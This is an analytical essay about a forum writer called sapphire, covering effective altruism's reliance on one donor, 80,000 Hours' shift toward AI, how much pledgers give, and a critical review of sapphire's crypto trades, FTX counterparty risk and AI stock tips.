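Sapphire still thought that the founders of GiveWell, who include Karnofsky, had done an amazing job of researching charities and convincing Moskovitz to give, and that a large part of the good EA had done came from their work. A user called AnonymousTurtle doubted that they deserved credit for the money, believing that Moskovitz would have donated a similar amount anyway, about as cost-effectively as the Gates Foundation. If sapphire is right, the work that led to much of the good EA has done also made the movement dependent on one fortune.

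### What 80,000 Hours made official

Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the careers charity would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The charity thought AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. It would keep its existing pages on other causes online. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025), a young reader, objected less to the decision than to its suddenness, because student groups used the charity's website as a neutral introduction to EA.

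Sapphire replied that the announcement only codified "what has been long true". Although money went to other causes, sapphire said, the most influential and engaged people had always concentrated on AI, and staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism heavily favoured it. Sapphire strongly preferred the new honesty and thought it would help young people form their own opinions. This partly persuaded BiologyTranslated.

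Sarah Cheng recalled that AI hardly came up in the introductory course before the week on longtermism. She also pointed to a post about where the Centre's staff donated, in which animal welfare seemed to be a more common choice than AI safety, though only some of the staff had taken part. The donations are weaker evidence of the staff's priorities than they look, because someone can believe that AI is the most important problem, work on it all week and still give to animal charities since AI safety already has a billionaire funding it.

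Another reader, who knew the handbook from about 2022, was also confused by sapphire's account of it, then found older posts suggesting that people had complained about its emphasis on AI seven years earlier. This reader guessed that people who had been around for a long time hadn't noticed how much the handbook and the staff had changed since. That reconciles sapphire's memory with Cheng's fairly well. Sapphire was probably describing a real fault in an old edition, and Cheng a later edition that had corrected it.

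If so, "always" is wrong, and 80,000 Hours did more than announce a settled fact. Other accounts also describe a movement that is still changing. *The soul of EA is in trouble* compares the number of people who now identify only as working on AI safety to a tidal wave, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups at universities. Some resistance came from inside 80,000 Hours. Koehler (2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the web team should keep teaching EA's traditional ideas and ways of thinking.

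### How much members give

Effective altruism would need its billionaires less if its ordinary members gave generously. Sapphire thought they didn't, partly because many had joined out of concern about existential risk, and it takes very little altruism to care whether you and everyone you know will die. The disputed figure of $1 million for Giving What We Can pledgers came up in this argument. Jeff Kaufman read the chart as showing just below $300,000.

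Kaufman and sapphire measured slightly different things. Kaufman used the income at which a fitted line reached 10 per cent, while sapphire had defined the threshold as the income X for which pledgers earning *at least* X gave, on average, at least X/10.

That definition makes sapphire's figure harder to defend. Suppose Kaufman's line is right and pledgers with incomes of $300,000 or more give at least a tenth on average at every income level. Their average income is at least $300,000, so their average donation is at least $30,000. They therefore pass sapphire's test at $300,000, and a group with a lower minimum income might pass it too. If Kaufman was also right that the fitted line ran too low at the top, the real crossing point is lower still.

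Kaufman was therefore much closer. The chart appears to come from the 2020 EA Survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The survey was voluntary, and pledgers who keep their promise may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would make the group look more generous than it is. But that bias would have to be very large to move the threshold to a million.

Sapphire's less dramatic figure, that effective altruists earning $100,000 to $200,000 give around 5 per cent of their income, is more plausible. It is compatible with a line that reaches 10 per cent just under $300,000. At that rate, someone earning $150,000 who had pledged 10 per cent would give $7,500 instead of $15,000. One year's donations can be misleading because some people save and give large amounts later, as sapphire did after windfalls. Even so, if the 5 per cent figure is about right, many well-paid members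 give much less than the 10 per cent in the movement's best-known pledge.

### Retirement without blame

Sapphire wanted the inside game's promoters to retire, or be made to, but wrote, "There is no need to blame anyone for mistakes." In sapphire's view, the people who made the decisions had reasons for them but chose wrong.

A reader asked whether anyone whose decision turned out badly should have to go, and whether this would discourage bets that are worth making even though they will probably fail. The worry is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a bet succeeds with probability q, does good worth G if it succeeds and does harm worth L if it fails. It is worth making when

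qG > (1 − q)L.

Now let failure also cost the leader's job, and let the leader sincerely believe that staying in the job is worth V to the world. The leader will make the bet only when

qG > (1 − q)(L + V).

With a 20 per cent chance of success, a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, the bet is clearly good, since the expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is 8. If the leader values staying on at 20, the expected loss for the leader rises to 24 and the leader turns the bet down. Even a leader who cares only about doing good will make the same choice if they think the successor would be worse.

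The objection works against a general rule of removing people for bad outcomes, but the reader later accepted that sapphire probably meant something narrower. The objection also assumes that leaders would otherwise weigh the bet correctly, which sapphire disputes. People whose friends, relatives or investments stand to gain from the inside game have a reason to overrate it, and the risk of losing their position would counteract that. The objection is therefore weakest for the leaders whose conflicts sapphire named.

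Sapphire's refusal to blame anyone weakens the proposal. If the leaders had good reasons and were unlucky, removing them teaches their successors to be timid. If their judgment was compromised, that is a reason to replace them whatever the outcome. Sapphire could still have avoided blaming them by comparing them to a judge who steps aside from a relative's case without admitting wrongdoing. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested judging leaders by how they had treated dissent. They could stay if they had called the decision difficult and listened to opponents, but not if they had used their influence to make opponents look stupid. This test is fairer than judging by the outcome alone, and it would still exclude some of the people sapphire had in mind.

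Nobody has the authority to carry out a purge. EA has no members' vote, and its organisations answer to their own boards and funders. Some prominent people have left voluntarily, but Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went to Anthropic, which is not the outcome sapphire wanted.

### New organisations and public pressure

Sapphire argued that reforming EA would be hard, but that anyone can found a new charity without permission, and it can start with a better culture. It could accept money from individual effective altruists but nothing connected with Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or Moskovitz. A user called huw replied that AIM, which helps people found charities, was already doing this quite well for global health and animal welfare, though it was less open than a community that anyone can join.

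For AI, the nearest example is PauseAI US, where the hardships of independence from the big funders may have fallen mostly on the founder. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore describes having to leave a job at Rethink Priorities to pursue the work, and eventually losing the comforts of a community she loved. She still came back to the EA Forum to ask its readers for donations.

If 8,000 pledgers earned an average of $100,000 and gave 5 per cent, together they would give $40 million a year, or $80 million if they all gave the full 10 per cent they pledged. That could pay for many campaign groups, but it could not replace Open Philanthropy, which gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of the pledgers' money also already goes to other causes. Sapphire's rule would work for a small movement opposed to the AI companies, but not for EA at its present size.

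Sapphire's remaining remedy is to make complaints against powerful people public. Sapphire argued that private processes rarely change anything, because the people who run them are usually loyal to the existing leadership, while public statements, even anonymous ones, create pressure. One reader with years of experience with such complaints replied that private processes sometimes work and are easier on the people who complain, whose interests should come first. Sapphire agreed that private processes are often better for those people, but still thought that only publicity reliably removes anyone from power.

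Another reader questioned whether private processes have to be loyal to the leadership. An outside body with independent control and its own long-term funding, loosely modelled on the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, could investigate in private and publish data on its findings and the organisations' responses. This would meet most of sapphire's objection without asking people to go public. But somebody would have to pay for it, and if Open Philanthropy did, the body would need an endowment or some other guarantee that the funder couldn't withdraw its money before sapphire had reason to trust it.

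## Betting on beliefs: the crypto advice and the collapse of FTX

The movement was short of independent donors and might have had more if its members had bought Bitcoin when they first discussed it. LessWrong's first post about Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a bitcoin cost 91 cents, and Gwern, a well-known writer on the site, suggested that the price could one day pass $10,000, which it later did. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), Scott Alexander used a survey of his blog's readers to find out who had profited. Among those who had come to the blog from LessWrong, 15 per cent had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency and 3 per cent had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the posts and looked up how to buy bitcoin, but gave up when he found a lot of technical instructions.

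The C grade is hard to justify. The LessWrong group did better than the blog's readers as a whole, 9 per cent of whom had made $1,000, but Alexander had no figures for similar people elsewhere, such as programmers who had never heard of LessWrong. Bitcoin also looks like a fair test mainly because it succeeded. The essay's diagnosis, which sapphire adopted, was that people had reached the right conclusion and done nothing about it.

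Sapphire developed this in *The EMH is False* and two further LessWrong posts, published on 28 March and 11 April 2021. The first post gives excessive modesty as the answer to the taunt "If you are so smart why aren't you rich?" The third describes a 2015 thread that encouraged readers to buy bitcoin at around $230. The thread had 4 upvotes, and a comment on it had 26.

### Which hypothesis is false

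Economists usually state the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) as the claim that prices reflect the available information. Sapphire attacked a practical version of it, that chances to beat an index fund are very rare, too small or too much work, so people who don't invest professionally should just buy the fund. Sapphire still thought a share's current price was probably about right, but that a convincing argument from a friend was enough reason to conclude otherwise.

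One commenter pointed out that borrowing is enough to refute this version, without any insight. If an index fund returns 7 per cent a year on average and loans cost 3 per cent, someone who borrows an amount equal to a tenth of their capital to buy more of the fund can expect 1.1 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.4 per cent, which beats the index only because they took more risk. A better version is that nobody can systematically beat the market *at the same level of risk*. Sapphire's main examples are meant to challenge this version too, because they were supposed to pay a lot at very little risk.

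### Two trades

The simpler trade used a token called TRUMPFEB on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The token would pay $1 if Donald Trump was president on 1 February 2021 and nothing otherwise. Traders who thought it overpriced could short it by selling tokens they didn't own and settling later. The token still cost 15 to 17 cents on 22 November 2020, nearly three weeks after Trump lost the election, and 5 or 6 cents in early January.

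Someone who shorted it at 16 cents risked 84 cents to make 16, a return of 19 per cent in ten weeks. The bet broke even if Trump had a 16 per cent chance of staying in office. For a trader who put the chance at 2 per cent, the expected profit on each token was

0.98 × 16 − 0.02 × 84 = 14 cents.

The tokens paid nothing, so the shorts won. That alone doesn't prove the price was wrong, since an event with a 16 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Comparing odds for the same event is more informative. In late March 2021, FTX traders gave the Tokyo Olympics a 76 per cent chance of taking place that year, against 86 per cent on the betting exchange Betfair, 92 per cent on the prediction market Polymarket and 98 per cent from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. The contracts differed slightly, but not enough to explain a gap that size. Sapphire recommended betting that the Games would go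 ahead, and they opened in July. Sapphire had made the same kind of comparison before the presidential election. *Bet On Biden* noted that a Biden contract cost 65 or 66 cents, although Nate Silver's forecast gave Biden about an 80 per cent chance.

Making money from the mistake was harder than spotting it. FTX barred Americans, and PredictIt, which accepted them, had low betting limits and high fees. One commenter tried to bet on Polymarket but couldn't get money into the account, though sapphire knew someone who had made more than $100,000 there. Another commenter, who had co-founded a crypto hedge fund that made a trading profit on 1,081 of 1,093 days, thought small, awkward markets could be beaten but the main stock market mostly couldn't. The election bets support that narrower view much better than they support the claim in sapphire's title.

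The second trade used perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that track an asset's price. Every hour, FTX compared the average price of a coin with the average price of its perpetual. If the perpetual's price was higher, its buyers paid its sellers 1/24 of the difference, and if it was lower, the sellers paid the buyers. Perpetuals made it easy to bet with borrowed money, so in the rising market of early 2021 they usually cost more than the coins.

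Sapphire's trade was to buy a coin and short the same amount of its perpetual. If the coin rose by $1,000, the trader gained $1,000 on the coin and lost about $1,000 on the short, which left the hourly payment as profit. If a bitcoin costs $50,000 and the perpetual $50,100, the trader receives a twenty-fourth of the $100 gap, or $4.17, in the first hour, and $100 a day for as long as the gap lasts. Over 30 days, that would be 6 per cent of the bitcoin's price.

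Sapphire showed an account worth about $32,000 that had received just over $5 in an hour. At that rate it would make about $840 a week, or 2.6 per cent. Sapphire expected the rate to fall somewhat but still return at least 5 per cent over the next month. A commenter who checked Bitcoin on Binance, another exchange, found a gap that would pay only about half that, and guessed that the return would be 20 per cent over the coming year. Sapphire had warned that the high rates would not last, and a later comment reported that the opportunity had gone.

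Sapphire said so much profit was still available because large firms, though making the trade, couldn't close the gap. Many firms may also have been unwilling to leave their capital with a young offshore exchange. The trader had to keep collateral there, so part of the return could have been payment for counterparty risk, the chance that the exchange would fail to give the money back. If that risk was large enough, the trade didn't refute the risk-adjusted EMH.

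### The risk that FTX would not pay

Several commenters thought sapphire had badly underestimated this risk. One recalled that banks saw almost no danger in dealing with Lehman Brothers in 2006, and asked whether FTX was really safer than a large investment bank. Another said that seeing no losses so far didn't mean sapphire knew the risk was close to zero.

Sapphire replied that exchanges had operated for years and rarely lost customers' money. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the lending and trading, sapphire put expected losses at 1.6 to 2.75 per cent a year. Sapphire thought the figure for centralised exchanges such as FTX was probably a tenth of that, or roughly 0.2 per cent, and asked the critics for credible evidence of a risk above 10 per cent.

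Some evidence supported sapphire. A reader found figures suggesting that thieves took 1 to 5 per cent of all bitcoin each year from 2011 to 2014 but less than 1 per cent a year afterwards. However, many owners keep their coins off exchanges, so these figures understate the danger to someone who leaves money on an exchange.

In April 2021 sapphire challenged a critic to bet on whether FTX would lose a substantial amount of its users' funds within a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, 19 months later, so sapphire would have won. But FTX was already dangerous during that year. At the 2023 trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, another co-founder testified that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, had had special access to customers' money since 2019. Because the fraud could stay hidden for more than a year, a one-year bet was a poor test of it.

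The collapse is strong evidence against sapphire's estimate. If the risk was 0.2 per cent a year, FTX had about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing within 19 months. If it was 10 per cent a year, the chance was about 15 per cent, nearly fifty times as high. Critics also didn't single out FTX in hindsight, because sapphire had named it beforehand.

Sapphire's other argument, that the returns more than made up for the risk, holds up better. Let g be the monthly gain and p the monthly chance of losing everything. The trade breaks even when

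(1 − p)(1 + g) = 1, so p = g / (1 + g).

With a gain of 5 per cent, p is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent a month. Over a year that is a 44 per cent chance of ruin, far more than the 10 per cent sapphire had asked the critics to demonstrate. So while the high payments lasted, the trade was worth making even if FTX was quite dangerous. It was much less attractive at the commenter's 20 per cent a year, because a 10 per cent chance of total loss reduces the expected return to 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 − 1), about what an investor might hope for from an index fund.

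How much to stake is a separate question. Someone who kept all their savings in the trade for 19 months, with a 1 per cent monthly risk of losing everything and a 5 per cent monthly gain otherwise, would double their money on average but have a 17 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, gives the share of savings to invest as (1 − p) − p/g, where p is the monthly risk and g is the monthly gain. With a 5 per cent gain, that share is 79 per cent at a monthly risk of 1 per cent, 37 per cent at 3 per cent and zero at 4.8 per cent, and someone who doesn't know p should stake less.

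Sapphire told a commenter that a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole investment was acceptable in a favourable bet, which is reasonable for a modest stake. But *The EMH is False* opens by telling readers that they can lose 1 or 2 per cent at most. That limit roughly held for movements in the price gap, but not if the exchange failed. The post could have done real harm, because a reader who believed the claim had no reason to limit their stake.

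FTX's customers have recovered much more than seemed likely in 2022. The bankruptcy plan took effect in January 2025 and gave people with claims of up to $50,000 about 119 per cent of what FTX owed them. Customers of the international exchange with larger claims had received 78 per cent by the end of September 2025, with more to come. These percentages use prices from November 2022, when a bitcoin cost less than $17,000, so people who held bitcoin on FTX missed its later rise. Someone in sapphire's hedged trade had a fairly steady dollar amount at stake, and mostly lost the use of that money for two or three years. Nobody could have counted on this recovery, which came partly from selling FTX's stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion.

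### Betting on AI

If rationalists had foreseen the importance of AI, they could have invested in it. Sapphire thought they should have acted in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and listed how various investments had done in the five years since. Shares in Nvidia had risen 15-fold, in the chip-maker AMD 30-fold and in Tesla 14-fold, while a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had doubled.

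Nvidia, AMD and Tesla account for nearly all of the list's advantage over a general technology fund. Equal stakes in all ten AI investments on the list would have grown about eightfold. Without those three, the rest would have grown 3.2-fold, hardly more than the fund's threefold rise.

Commenters also doubted that AI had caused the gains. One attributed the rise of Nvidia and AMD almost entirely to cryptocurrency mining and video games, and another said that AMD's chips were barely usable for training AI at the time. If they were right, an investor who bought AMD because of AlphaGo would have become rich for the wrong reason. Another commenter raised the problem of hindsight, saying that pizza lovers could claim they should obviously have bought Domino's, which had grown 25-fold in ten years. As a fair test, the same commenter proposed making 20 independent predictions that a share will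 beat the index over the next year and seeing whether at least 15 come true. Guesswork would pass about 2 per cent of the time.

Sapphire never did quite that, but did publish a list of stock picks before the results were known. The EA Forum post *semi conductor ai stocks discussion* dates from late November 2022 or soon after, since it mentions both the failure of FTX and a Diplomacy-playing AI that Meta had "just released". Its main picks were the chip manufacturer TSMC, Google, Samsung, Nvidia, ASML (which makes machines for chip factories) and Intel. Sapphire gave a reason and a drawback for each but no weights.

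Between the end of that November and the end of 2024, Nvidia rose about eightfold and TSMC more than doubled. Equal stakes in all six would have beaten the S&P 500, which gained about 44 per cent, even if the other four had become worthless. This time AI was clearly the reason for the gains. This result is much better evidence than the backtest, though it still comes from one good idea and one enormous winner.

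A sound view of AI can also lead to a bad investment if the price is too high. Jonas V, a LessWrong user, cited evidence from 2013 that long-dated options that pay out only after a large rise lose money on average, perhaps because gamblers bid up their price. Later, sapphire recommended Nvidia options of this type for short timelines.

### Passing on tips

Sapphire wanted rationalists to invest as a group, and the posts of March and April 2021 give rules for doing so. The first rule is to tell your friends about an investment before you buy it. People prefer to wait until the price has gone up, because then they can't look foolish, but by then their friends have missed the gain. Sapphire had often heard of an idea only after the price had doubled. Announcing investments in advance also creates a record that others can check, including the failures. For example, Sapphire announced a plan to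 buy a token called BSC Launcher the next day, then added that it seemed to be a scam.

A tip should also come with a complete plan, simple enough for a friend to follow. Gwern, who in 2011 had foreseen bitcoin at $10,000 and by 2021 kept everything in an index fund, described an acquaintance who sold all their shares before the Covid crash. The acquaintance never bought back in, and so missed a year in which Gwern's fund returned 21 per cent. Sapphire agreed that selling with no plan was bad practice.

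For volatile assets, sapphire's own plan was to sell 20 per cent of the holding each time the price doubled and nothing when it fell. After n doublings, an initial $100 holding would be worth 100 × 1.6ⁿ dollars, plus the cash from the sales.

Solana, sapphire's most successful cryptocurrency recommendation, shows the effect of this rule. Sapphire recommended it at around $2, in late 2020 by one account and early January 2021 by another. It peaked at $260 in 2021 and had fallen to about $10 by the end of 2022. Someone who put in $100 at $2 and followed the rule would have sold seven times, collecting $1,723 and keeping coins worth about $105. Someone who bought at $25 in April 2021, when sapphire still thought Solana worth buying, would have sold three times and ended with about $227. But for someone who bought at $150, the price never doubled, so they would have sold nothing under the rule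 and their $100 would have shrunk to about $7.

So the plan worked well for people who acted on the tip when sapphire gave it, but failed those who heard about it late. Sapphire did later advise against buying crypto until the market turned, and told readers to keep some cash for a deep fall. The plan also didn't cover the danger of holding Solana on FTX. Sapphire intended to sell most of the Solana if Bankman-Fried abandoned it, so anyone who held it on FTX was relying on him both to keep backing the coin and to keep their holdings safe.

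Jonas V later went through twelve of sapphire's tips and estimated that an investor who put a tenth of their portfolio into each would have made about five times as much as the broad market. The arithmetic is right, but two tips produced the whole gain: Solana, up 1,000 per cent, and Meta DAO, a crypto project governed by prediction markets, up 1,600 per cent. The other ten together would have lost 1 to 2 per cent. Alexander had similarly concluded from Bitcoin that someone who takes many long shots needs only one to succeed. But with only two big winners, it's hard to tell skill from luck, and Jonas V hadn't looked into many of sapphire's other tips.

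One losing bet shows how much can depend on a rough guess. In *Spirit Airlines Merger Play*, sapphire estimated that shares in the American airline would rise 90 per cent if a planned merger went through and fall 60 per cent if it didn't. On those figures, the bet was good if the merger had more than a 40 per cent chance. A reader looked at the options market and thought traders expected a smaller rise. If the gain was only 58 per cent, the break-even chance rose to 51 per cent. A court blocked the merger, and the shares lost about half their value.

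Sapphire reports doing very well from the advice, getting the money out of FTX in time and ending two years of investing with about eight times as much as before, after tax. In March 2021, sapphire had admitted that the gains up to then owed a lot to the crypto boom and could not be repeated. Sapphire also reports never having had a high-paying job, which makes giving away half of the crypto windfalls a larger sacrifice than it would be for someone with a good salary.

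Sapphire says that "many people I got into" Solana did not sell at the top. These friends had chosen to follow sapphire's advice, as sapphire's test for risky projects requires. But some of them knew about the investment mainly from sapphire's confidence in it. When a tip goes wrong, the people who took it can lose their savings, while the person who gave it can lose a reputation.
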